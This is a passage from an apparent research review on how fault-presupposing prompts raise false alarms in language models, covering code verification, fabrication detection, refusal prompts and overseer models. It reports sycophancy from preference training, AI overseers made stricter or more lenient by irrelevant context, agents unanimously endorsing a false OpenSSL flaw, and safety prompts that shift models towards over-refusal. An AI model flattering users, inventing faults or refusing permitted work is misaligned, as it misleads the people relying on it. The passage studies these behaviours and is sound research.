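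*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) had already found the same pattern in three models, using only correct programs. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 78.0% when it also had to explain, and 89.0% when it also had to offer a fix. The corresponding rates were 22.0%, 30.5% and 33.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 40.9%, 43.3% and 47.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The GPT-4o rates are well above those in the later study, which used a model and a collection with the same names, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

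The result is more surprising because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model that followed this order had not yet written any reasons when it answered no, so listing suspicious signs could not have led it to report a fault. Such listing is one possible reason why step-by-step prompts increased false alarms in the studies of manipulation and lies. Here, asking for an explanation and a fix was apparently enough to change the answer.

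### What the models said was wrong

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code in 4,190 cases. In nearly half, the model reported faulty logic or a missing step, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that was not in the description. In 13%, it reported a mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare.

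These reasons are fabricated evidence when neither the code nor the description supports them. They also resemble what a competent reviewer would say. For example, boundary mistakes are common in real programs, so a developer would have to check a report of one before dismissing it.

Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the verdict and explanation in every answer, without judging the code itself. It found 61 contradictions in its own answers. In 93% of them, it had rejected the program but described the code as correct in its explanation.

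Not every rejection of a reference program is a mistake. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a short description may allow several behaviours, so a model might reject a program based on a different but reasonable interpretation. This could explain part of the high rejection rate on MBPP with the shortest prompt, but it does not explain why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many of the same programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

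### Looking for violations

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, compared asking models to look for faults with asking them to check for correctness, which neither study by Jin and Chen did. They tested this on security flaws, using 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a known vulnerability and 435 harmless counterparts. In one prompt they told the models to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and in another to "identify potential violations" of those guidelines. Both prompts required a yes-or-no answer on whether the code was vulnerable.

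All eight models raised more false alarms when prompted to look for violations. The increase was 8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for Qwen3 Coder, which went from flagging 44% of the harmless code to flagging 75%. Those were the smallest and largest increases, with Claude in between. Every model also caught more of the real violations, by 6 to 30 points.

Even when told to verify, GPT-5.2 flagged 79% of the harmless code, and it flagged 93% when told to look for violations. As in the study of irony in Chinese posts, a model that already flags most harmless texts has little room to get worse.

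Shahriar and colleagues point out that the two prompts set different tasks. Code can break a guideline without being open to attack, so a model might find a real violation and then wrongly answer that the code is vulnerable. Similarly, an office message can be curt without being hostile. A model prompted to look for potential problems may report the curtness, then wrongly label the message hostile when it has to answer yes or no.

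### When detection is the only task

A model might also report more problems because finding them is its only task. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking models to spot fabricated research. It used 50 real submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 50 papers that an AI system had written without running any experiments.

In one version, the model wrote an ordinary review and reported whether the paper was at risk of containing fabricated or unsupported content. In the other, it only reported on that risk. The model was asked for evidence in both versions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of fabricated papers that the model flagged, followed by the percentage of real papers it flagged.

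| Model | Review plus detection | Detection only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 81.6 / 44.9 | 98.0 / 84.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.0 / 8.0 | 64.0 / 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.0 / 12.0 |

When detection was its only task, o3 flagged nearly every fabricated paper but also 84.0% of the real ones. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models also flagged more papers, both fabricated and real.

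The combined task had a drawback, since o4-mini and GPT-4.1 caught none of the fabricated papers when they also had to write a review. o4-mini was already poor at detection, and flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones even when detection was its only task.

Both prompts told the models to look for fabrication, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a review, not of mentioning fabrication. Adding a review might make the models less suspicious, because it requires them to consider a paper's strengths as well as its faults, or it might just distract them from detection. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

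A few of the real papers may also contain unsupported claims, since Jiang and colleagues chose them because they were conference submissions, not because anyone had checked their results. This is unlikely to account for a rate of 84.0%, and o3 read papers from the same collection with both prompts.

### A security flaw that one test refuted

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which using more models to check a finding failed badly. Agarwal had many AI agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps, search for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported a serious flaw. More than 80 of them endorsed it, including some assigned to argue against proposed findings. Ten agents assigned to review the flaw endorsed it unanimously.

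The supposed flaw was a padding oracle. Encrypted messages often include filler, called padding. If a program reveals whether the padding is valid, an attacker can send it many altered copies of a message and work out the message's contents from the responses.

The agents wrongly assumed that valid padding always let OpenSSL recover the real key and decrypt the message. They concluded that an attacker could tell valid padding from invalid by whether decryption succeeded. Valid padding gives the real key only for the original message. An altered message with valid padding gives a wrong key, so decryption fails just as it does when the padding is invalid.

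Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which meant that an attacker would have learned nothing and that all the previous reasoning was wrong.

Agarwal thinks the agents agreed because they shared the same training and so made the same mistake. In that case, 80 endorsements are little stronger evidence than one. Agreement also misled him about a real flaw in lcms2, an image-colour library. The agents unanimously dismissed it, and he recovered it only by assigning another agent to look for a practical way to trigger it.

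This is one person's account of his own project, and it has no comparison with a neutral instruction. The agents might have made the same mistake if he had asked them to explain how OpenSSL handles padding. The account does show that a model's false finding can survive extensive checking when the checkers only reason about it. Someone checking a claim of concealed hostility has no equivalent of running the code unless they can ask the writer or people who know the circumstances.

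Across seven projects, the agents proposed about 171 security flaws, and the review process rejected about 135 of them. At least one rejection was wrong, since the lcms2 flaw was real. Agarwal also reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, permanently ended their rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The maintainers had to read these submissions, which may have come from many kinds of prompts.

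### Reviewers with few false flags

Newer models can look for errors without reporting mostly false ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers, and eleven of those reviewers on 15 machine-learning papers as well. They planted 357 errors, such as a wrong sign in an equation or a misquoted source, in copies of the papers. They also gave each reviewer the unaltered papers and checked the problems it reported in them.

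For ten of the twelve reviewers, fewer than 9% of the problems they reported in the unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false. The exceptions were two small models that their developers had trained or adapted to review papers, and these also found almost none of the planted errors. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine other reviewers and ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% for the remaining three.

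These rates can't be compared directly with the 73.2% of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o rejected, because the denominators differ. Zubeldia and colleagues divided the number of false flags by the total number of flags, while Jin and Chen divided the number of correct programs that were rejected by the total number of correct programs. The audit's rate therefore measures how often a reported problem is false, not how often a sound paper receives a false report.

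The share of flags that are false can differ greatly from the share of papers that receive a false flag. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, of which 3 (2.8%) were false. If each false flag was in a different paper, 20% of the papers received one. GPT-5.5, with a simple prompt, raised 131 flags on the machine-learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were false. Those 12 could have been in as few as one paper or as many as 12 of the 15.

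As in Lyon's calculations for child interviews, the share of flags that are false depends on how many real errors there are to find. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct HumanEval programs and all 164 buggy ones, so 42% of its rejections were false. If it had judged only correct programs in the same way, all of its rejections would have been false. The unaltered papers were ordinary preprints, which can contain mistakes, so a reviewer could raise many flags on them and be right about most. A collection of friendly emails might contain nothing to find, in which case every flag would be false.

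The method of checking may also have kept the rates low. A model first kept only the problems that a reviewer had stated clearly, leaving out tentative ones. Problems that remained in doubt after checking did not count as false. Panels of models then judged the flags about citations and general issues. If the panels shared the reviewers' mistakes, as Agarwal's agents did, they would have confirmed some false flags. No human checked any of these decisions about false flags.

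Software that can test equations checked the flags about mathematics. Among the stronger reviewers, 30% of these flags were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The models may be worse at mathematics, but the software may also have caught false flags that a panel of models would have accepted.

The audit is stronger evidence on the effect of the prompt, because six of the reviewers came from running three models with two prompts each. The simple prompt was one sentence that asked for a referee report and did not mention errors. The other was a 978-line detection-oriented instruction that detailed how to check the mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency.

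With the long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 72.2% of the planted errors in the machine-learning papers, up from 43.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 51.1%, up from 11.1%. The share of false flags on these papers rose for all three models. On the astrophysics papers, it rose from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude but fell from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5.

The share of flags that are false can rise even when their number falls. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the machine-learning papers, down from 131, and 9 of them were false, down from 12. The false share rose from 9% to 13% because the model raised fewer flags about general issues, which were usually right. It also found 81.1% of the planted errors, up from 63.9%.

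## Do such instructions sharpen a model's judgement or only make it readier to say yes?

In tests already described, OpenAI's o3 flagged more papers, both fabricated and real, when it only looked for fabricated research than when it also wrote a review. Its rates give a sensitivity (d') of 1.03 with the review and 1.06 without it, while its criterion (c) falls from −0.39 to −1.52. Without the review, o3 was much readier to report fabrication but no better at recognising it.

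When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers with the 978-line prompt, it found more of the planted errors and raised fewer false flags. If the prompt had only made the model readier to report errors, false flags would normally have increased too, so the prompt probably improved its judgement.

Several studies from 2026 separate the two effects more systematically, though none of them tests for hostility.

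### Refusing dangerous requests

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, affect refusals. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity. One vague refusal prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit versions described which requests to refuse, and the most detailed ones added what to do in unclear cases.

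Thirteen models received these prompts along with the same requests, some dangerous and some that only sounded dangerous. A refusal counted as a hit if the request was dangerous and as a false alarm if it was safe.

The kind of prompt affected the criterion more than sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured these effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was .286 for the criterion and .080 for sensitivity. All 13 models were readier to refuse with the refusal prompts (average criterion c of 0.30) than with the answering prompts (0.55). The differences in sensitivity between the two kinds of prompt were small and varied from model to model. Sensitivity depended far more on which model was answering (partial eta squared of .914).

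Clearer prompts also made the models readier to refuse. The average response criterion (c) fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with the most detailed. Average sensitivity (d') was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, and these differences could be due to chance.

The models may have refused more because the detailed prompts named refusal as an option, rather than because those prompts were clearer. The vague answering prompts do not mention refusal, but the detailed ones include instructions such as "if it is clearly harmful, refuse". The detailed versions of several other kinds of prompt add similar sentences. If this explanation is right, the shift would be closer to the effect of mentioning hostility.

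The study counts a danger as detected only if the model refuses the request. A model that recognises the danger but responds with a question or a safe alternative therefore counts as having missed it. This could explain why d' was slightly lower for the clarification prompts (2.28) than for the answering prompts (2.46).

The evidence is also limited for the strongest models. Ten open models each received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the kind of prompt still affected the criterion more (.215) than sensitivity (.060). Only eight of those requests were dangerous, which is too few to measure any one model's sensitivity well.

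### Assuming that a research proposal is weak

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, had models judge documents, which is closer to looking for hostility in a message. They extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR. They labelled 458 of these proposals weak and 641 sound, based on the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, and excluded papers with middling scores.

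Twelve models classified each proposal with two prompts. The standard prompt described weak and sound proposals and asked the model to choose between them. The strict prompt listed faults to penalise and told the model to default to "low" soundness unless there was clear evidence of rigour. Unlike "Identify the concealed hostility", the strict prompt did not presuppose a fault.

On average, the models caught 80.1% of the weak proposals with the strict prompt, up from 26.0% with the standard one. But they recognised only 36.2% of the sound proposals, down from 91.8%.

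Ho and colleagues did not calculate d' or c, but both can be calculated from their published rates if a weak proposal counts as the signal and "low soundness" as a yes. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hit rate of .282 and a false alarm rate of .028. The corresponding z values are −0.58 and −1.91, so d' is about 1.33 and c about 1.24. With the strict prompt, the rates were .722 and .336. The z values are 0.59 and −0.42, so d' is about 1.01 and c about −0.08.

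The table gives the same calculation for six of the models. The first figure in each cell is for the standard prompt and the second is for the strict one.

| Model | Weak proposals caught | Sound proposals called weak | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% / 72.2% | 2.8% / 33.6% | 1.33 / 1.01 | 1.24 / −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% / 94.4% | 5.2% / 81.2% | 1.30 / 0.70 | 0.98 / −1.24 |
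| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% / 89.1% | 3.9% / 64.1% | 1.12 / 0.87 | 1.20 / −0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% / 87.1% | 1.1% / 75.0% | 0.69 / 0.46 | 1.94 / −0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26.6% / 95.6% | 9.4% / 83.2% | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.97 / −1.33 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 2.0% / 39.3% | 0.6% / 23.9% | 0.46 / 0.44 | 2.28 / 0.49 |

LLaMA's d' stayed near 0.45 while its criterion fell by 1.8. With the standard prompt, it labelled only about 13 of the 1,099 proposals weak, so its d' for that prompt is imprecise.

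The calculation is possible for ten of the twelve models. The strict prompt lowered the criterion of all ten, by between 1.1 and 2.8. Sensitivity fell by 0.2 to 0.6 for seven of them and hardly changed for the other three. The other two models' answers to the strict prompt varied too little to measure sensitivity, since GPT-5.4 called every proposal weak and GPT-5.4 mini called nearly every one weak.

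These figures depend on the reviewers' scores being right. The reviewers had read the full papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered the score of a sound plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models received. With these labels, the average hit rate rose from 35.2% to 85.0% and recognition of sound proposals fell from 91.1% to 32.5%, much as before. Among the six models for which d' can be calculated under both prompts, it fell for five and stayed near zero for the sixth. The reviewers' knowledge of the papers' results therefore does not seem to explain the finding.

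### How a score can improve while d' falls

Opus's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for weak and sound proposals, rose from 60.2 to 69.1 with the strict prompt. By this score alone, the prompt appears to have improved Opus's judgement.

The score rose because Opus was far too reluctant to call a proposal weak under the standard prompt. It missed 72% of the weak proposals, so its F1 on them was only about 43. The strict prompt moved its criterion close to the midpoint between the weak and sound proposals. Its F1 on weak proposals rose to about 66, while its F1 on sound ones fell from about 78 to 71, so the average went up. The share of all proposals it judged correctly rose only from about 68% to 69%.

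With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 had a more balanced criterion and the highest macro-F1 of any model, 69.6. The strict prompt made it label everything weak, and its macro-F1 fell to 29.4.

Dong and colleagues trained models to be readier to act by having each one imitate a copy of itself whose internal activations they had altered to favour acting. Sensitivity did not change significantly. On other tests of whether to act, the effect on accuracy again depended on the starting point. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had started too cautious. Where it had started too ready, accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell by up to four points, though in one case it fell by about ten.

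A model's false alarm rate also depends on its prompt. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether references are genuine, a single change to the prompt's wording could move the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Opus's d' could have fallen under the strict prompt without its judgement getting worse, because lowering the criterion is enough to reduce d' if the evidence varies more for weak proposals than for sound ones. We can check this by dividing the change in z(H) by the change in z(FA), which gives 1 when the spreads are equal and less than 1 when the signal, here the weak proposals, varies more. Cacioli obtained values from 0.52 to 0.84 for the three small models. Opus's two results give 0.78, so a change in the criterion alone could explain the whole fall. The results show no gain in sensitivity, but the unequal spreads could hide a small one.

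### More suspicious after reading about careful work

Other text in the prompt can also move the criterion, even when the instruction stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied overseers, which are models that check another model's work. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. One version of the recommendation met them all, and another broke exactly one. The overseer also received customer reviews, including one that exposed the faulty choice.

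Chen and colleagues told five overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence. They then varied the work trace, the assistant's account of the steps it took. The trace added no evidence about the restaurants. In the longest version, the assistant claimed to have specifically verified the requirement that its faulty recommendation failed to meet.

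| Work trace | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed account with a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers rejected more correct recommendations as the account of careful checking grew more detailed, although one might expect such an account to make them too trusting. Most of the increase came from three open models. The false alarm rate rose only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7.

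Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity. Their pooled figures are consistent with this, but the overseers caught almost every faulty recommendation from the start, so the hit rate could hardly rise. The estimate of d', the measure of sensitivity, therefore depends on a few misses. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%, and the published figures imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to less than 1. Either the model's judgement got worse, or the test was too easy to show the extra hits that a lower criterion would produce.

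Earlier work in the same conversation can make a model more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check solutions to mathematics problems. When a model had already checked and repaired a different solution, its false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 points lower than after an unrelated exchange of similar length.

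They repeated the test with five wordings of the instruction, which made 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion (c) moved towards leniency in all 15, and in 13 the change was too large to attribute to chance. No change in d' met that standard. But the smallest change they could detect in d' was twice the smallest they could detect in c, and most of the estimated changes in d' were slightly positive, so they may have missed a small improvement.

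Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tried explicit instructions to be strict or lenient. The strict instruction raised Qwen3.6-35B's false alarm rate by 12.3 points. Neither instruction had much effect on two of Google's Gemma models, so a prompt that makes one model more suspicious may have little effect on another.

Some instructions seem to harm judgement. When models were told that another task would follow the check, usually repairing any errors found, d' sometimes changed. For the two Qwen models, all 13 changes large enough to be reliable were decreases. This may be relevant to the code reviews in which GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when it also had to supply a fix.

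When a question calls for a yes or no, part of a model's criterion may be a preference for one of those words. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a certain tool would be wise, and then whether it would be a mistake, so that answering "no" now favoured using it. Four of the models had looked reluctant to use the tool mainly because they tended to answer "no". The other twelve were reluctant with both wordings. Similarly, a model that reports more hostility when asked "Is there any hostility here?" could have become readier to say "yes" to any question.

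### When an instruction could improve judgement

An instruction might raise sensitivity if it gave the model information it lacked or a method it would not otherwise use. Anyone would judge "Thanks for finally sending this" more accurately after learning that a fault in the finance system had caused the delay. The instruction "Identify the concealed hostility" gives no information about the manager or the file.

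Chen and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by labelling each review with the restaurant it described. Without labels, an overseer could read a complaint about prices without knowing which restaurant it concerned. Overseers cited this problem in about 60% of their reasons for rejecting correct recommendations, and in none once the reviews were labelled. When the trace was longest, labels cut Qwen3-Next's false alarms from 96% to 65% and those of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 58% to 30%.

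Every overseer still caught at least 94.7% of the faulty recommendations in every condition, so the labels probably improved judgement. Requiring more evidence before flagging a fault could also have reduced false alarms without losing many hits, because the faults were so easy to spot, but it would not explain why that complaint disappeared. The labels did not remove the effect of the trace, since the three open models still raised more false alarms as it became more detailed.

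Extra information does not always help. Ho and colleagues also tested ScholarEval, a system that looks up earlier research before scoring a proposal from 0 to 10. They counted scores below 8 as "low soundness" and compared its results with those from both of their prompts on the same 350 proposals.

| Method | Weak proposals caught | Sound proposals called weak | d' | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
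| Standard prompt | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0.56 | 47.5 |
| Strict prompt | 90.3% | 73.7% | 0.66 | 44.8 |
| ScholarEval | 34.0% | 26.7% | 0.21 | 53.6 |

ScholarEval had the best macro-F1 but the lowest d', which again shows that a more balanced criterion can improve a score. Only 103 of these proposals were weak, so the differences in d' could be due to chance, and they give no reason to think the added literature helped.

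A definition might help a model that misunderstands what it should look for. When Melis and colleagues added the sentence about implicit hate, Mistral-7B's d', calculated from its rates, rose from 1.34 to 1.42, while c fell from 0.06 to −0.07. The gain in d' is small at most, and it comes from only two hand-picked groups of posts. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), rewriting a hate speech policy in a style suited to human labellers raised accuracy by about five points, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the improvement came from better judgement or a better-placed criterion.

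Zhou's instruction to consider the writer's real intention may have raised sensitivity more, since it reduced errors on ironic posts much more than it increased false alarms. However, the labels are disputed.

How well any instruction can work also depends on how much evidence the text contains. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 had approved 77 of the originals but only 1 of the altered versions, a d' of about 3.1. On the real weak proposals, its d' with the standard prompt was 1.04. It could recognise a plan that plainly did not test its hypothesis, but it often missed the subtler weaknesses that reviewers had noticed. Deliberately concealed hostility is likely to resemble the subtler cases.

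Giving a model time to reason can help when the text can be checked carefully. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri switched on the built-in reasoning of two Qwen models, false alarm rates on correct mathematics fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other. They call the models much better auditors in this mode. A model cannot check a colleague's motives the way it can rework a mathematical step, and step-by-step prompts did not reduce GPT-4's false alarms on the film dialogues.

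Training can also raise sensitivity. Dong and colleagues trained four models on correct answers to their questions about tools, which raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other tests of when to act, so a model trained to recognise hostility in one kind of message might not recognise it in another.

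## Why do models do this, and is it what happened to the interviewed children?

Nobody has traced a model's false report of hostility to its cause. Researchers have studied five mechanisms that could each produce such a report, mostly using questions whose answers they can check. The mechanisms overlap, and more than one may contribute to the same answer.

### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually train assistants partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree.

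The founding study of this problem is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they analysed comparisons from Anthropic's training data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

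In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training increases agreement with a false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Dividing by a constant, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The share of answers that agree with the false belief then changes by

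p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Before training, a share p₁ of the model's answers agree with the belief and a share p₀ do not. The average multipliers for these two groups are m₁ and m₀. Training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀, but hardly changes it if the model was already nearly certain, meaning that p₁ or p₀ is close to zero.

Suppose training makes the multiplier three times as large for "hostile" as for "not hostile" whenever the user seems to expect hostility. A model that would have called a harmless message hostile 50% of the time now does so 75% of the time, while a rate of 2% rises to about 6%. False alarms would therefore increase most, in percentage points, on ambiguous messages. If the threefold ratio is the same for all messages, training makes the model more likely to answer "hostile" without changing which messages it rates as most hostile. This is a lower criterion with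 unchanged sensitivity.

Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments, in which rewards often favoured agreement. This shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They count a belief as the user's even if the wording only implies it, so their definition would cover the belief implied by "Identify the concealed hostility", which is that hostility is present.

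Users can also put pressure on a model after it has answered. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six older models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models reversed 15.5% to 34% of their verdicts when the user disagreed with whatever they had answered, and 4% to 11% when the user only asked "Are you sure?" and invited them to reconsider. Average accuracy fell by 6.3 points after the disagreement, but the published counts of reversals imply a fall of about 13 points, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

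Not every model has a general tendency to agree. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims that two things were associated.

Sycophancy is also different from obeying an instruction. Nobody appears to have tested the difference with a prompt such as "Identify the concealed hostility, though I doubt there is any." A model that follows the user's beliefs should report less hostility than it would without the last clause, while a model that follows the instruction should still report some.

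### Accepting what the question assumes

A model might also accept a false assumption and reason from it, as some of Loftus's viewers did when a question mentioned a barn. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested this with 1,104 German questions about politicians. Each question presupposed that a leader of one party had been active at another party's conference. One asked whether the audience applauded when Janine Wissler, of the Left party, stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD.

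These assumptions were absurd enough that people would likely reject them. GPT-4o accepted them in 10% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 50% and Mistral-7B in 92%.

A model that accepts a false assumption may lack the information to recognize it as false. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, therefore asked models about the same facts both directly and in loaded questions. If a model correctly states a party's position when asked directly but accepts the opposite position in a loaded question, missing information does not explain the error. They report that the models had considerable difficulty rejecting false beliefs.

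One loaded question asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls within the European Union. The AfD supports such controls, but Llama-3-8B accepted the false premise and added that voters showed signs of anger about it. This is much like answering "Identify the concealed hostility" with a hostile reading and an invented reason for it.

Models challenge false claims less often when a request is worded more forcefully. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of forcefulness, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting sources. With built-in reasoning on, the six models they tested failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the most demanding level. "Identify the concealed hostility"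 is closer to that level than to a neutral question, because the model can't do what it's asked unless there is concealed hostility to identify.

All these experiments relied on the model's general knowledge, but a model judging an email has the evidence in front of it. *Framing QA*, by Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), tested this situation by giving nine open models legal, financial and medical cases and asking multiple-choice questions about them. In one case, a customer wants to sue a shop that has closed, and the model has to decide what kind of legal problem this is. The correct answer is "courts", but a misleading version of the question asks whether it is a "consumer" problem.

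The table shows the accuracy of four of the models. In the last column, the question was neutral but drew attention to evidence that seemed to support a wrong answer.

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Neutral question, misleading evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 76.6% |
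| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

Naming an answer had a large effect even though the case remained visible. The gap between the first two columns was 60 points for the smallest model but only 6 for the largest, so leading models, which Kim and colleagues did not test, may be much harder to mislead in this way.

Accuracy was only 55% to 62% on neutral questions and higher on questions that drew attention to misleading evidence, perhaps because that evidence consisted of real details from the case. The drop in accuracy came from naming a wrong answer in the question.

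Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to reasoning from a false assumption rather than to sycophancy. Their results do not show which explanation is right, because a model that deferred to the user would make the same mistakes. Like "Is there any hostility here?", their questions only suggest an answer, and the model can say no.

If presupposition is an important cause, "Identify the concealed hostility" should produce more false alarms than "Is there any hostility here?" on the same texts that contain no hostility. The closest results are mixed. Mentioning an illusion made leading models report illusions in ordinary pictures, but telling models that a passage contained errors added few corrections in ErrorBench, where every passage did contain errors.

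### Confidence in a claim because someone stated it

A model can become more confident in a claim just because the prompt contains it. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility and cite Bruck and Ceci's research on children who change their memories to match what others suggest.

Their example is a model that does not know who Kang Ji-hwan is. If asked whether he was born in 1980, it might report 60% confidence. If asked separately about 1990, it might report 60% again, although he cannot have been born in both years. They point out that this is not necessarily irrational, because people who mention a claim often have some reason to. Likewise, a user who asks about hostility often has some reason to ask.

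Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rated its confidence in each of ten candidate answers separately, and they added up the ratings, allowing for answers that overlapped. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%, but it often did. It was also higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, which fits their hypothesis that models are most suggestible when they know least.

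They use this to correct a model's confidence. The model first gives an answer and then generates distractors, which are plausible alternatives to it. In separate prompts, it states its confidence in the answer and in each distractor. A small additional model checks which of these claims contradict each other, so that rewordings and compatible claims count for less. The corrected confidence is

confidence in the answer / total confidence in all the claims

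If the total is below 100%, the confidence does not change. The prompts must be separate because a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers add up. The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer.

On difficult factual questions, the average gap between GPT-4.1's confidence and its accuracy was 55 percentage points. The correction reduced the gap to 16 points, and the full method reduced it to 9. The chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 64% to 73% with the correction and 79% with the full method, so the method did more than lower the model's confidence. That chance was 61% when the method could use only the model's written answers and not the underlying probabilities.

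To apply the method to "Thanks for finally sending this", we would ask the model about several readings separately. Suppose it gives 70% to resentment, 80% to simple relief and 50% to a neutral remark about timing, which add up to 200%. If these readings excluded each other, we would divide each figure by that total, and the corrected confidence in resentment would be 35%. But a writer can be relieved and resentful at once. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested their method on factual questions and biographies, not on motives.

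The children who watched the janitor followed interviewers who excused him as well as those who accused him. A suggestible model should likewise become more confident that a message is friendly when someone suggests that it is. If only hostile suggestions raise the model's confidence, the cause is something other than suggestibility.

### Taking a warning as a base rate

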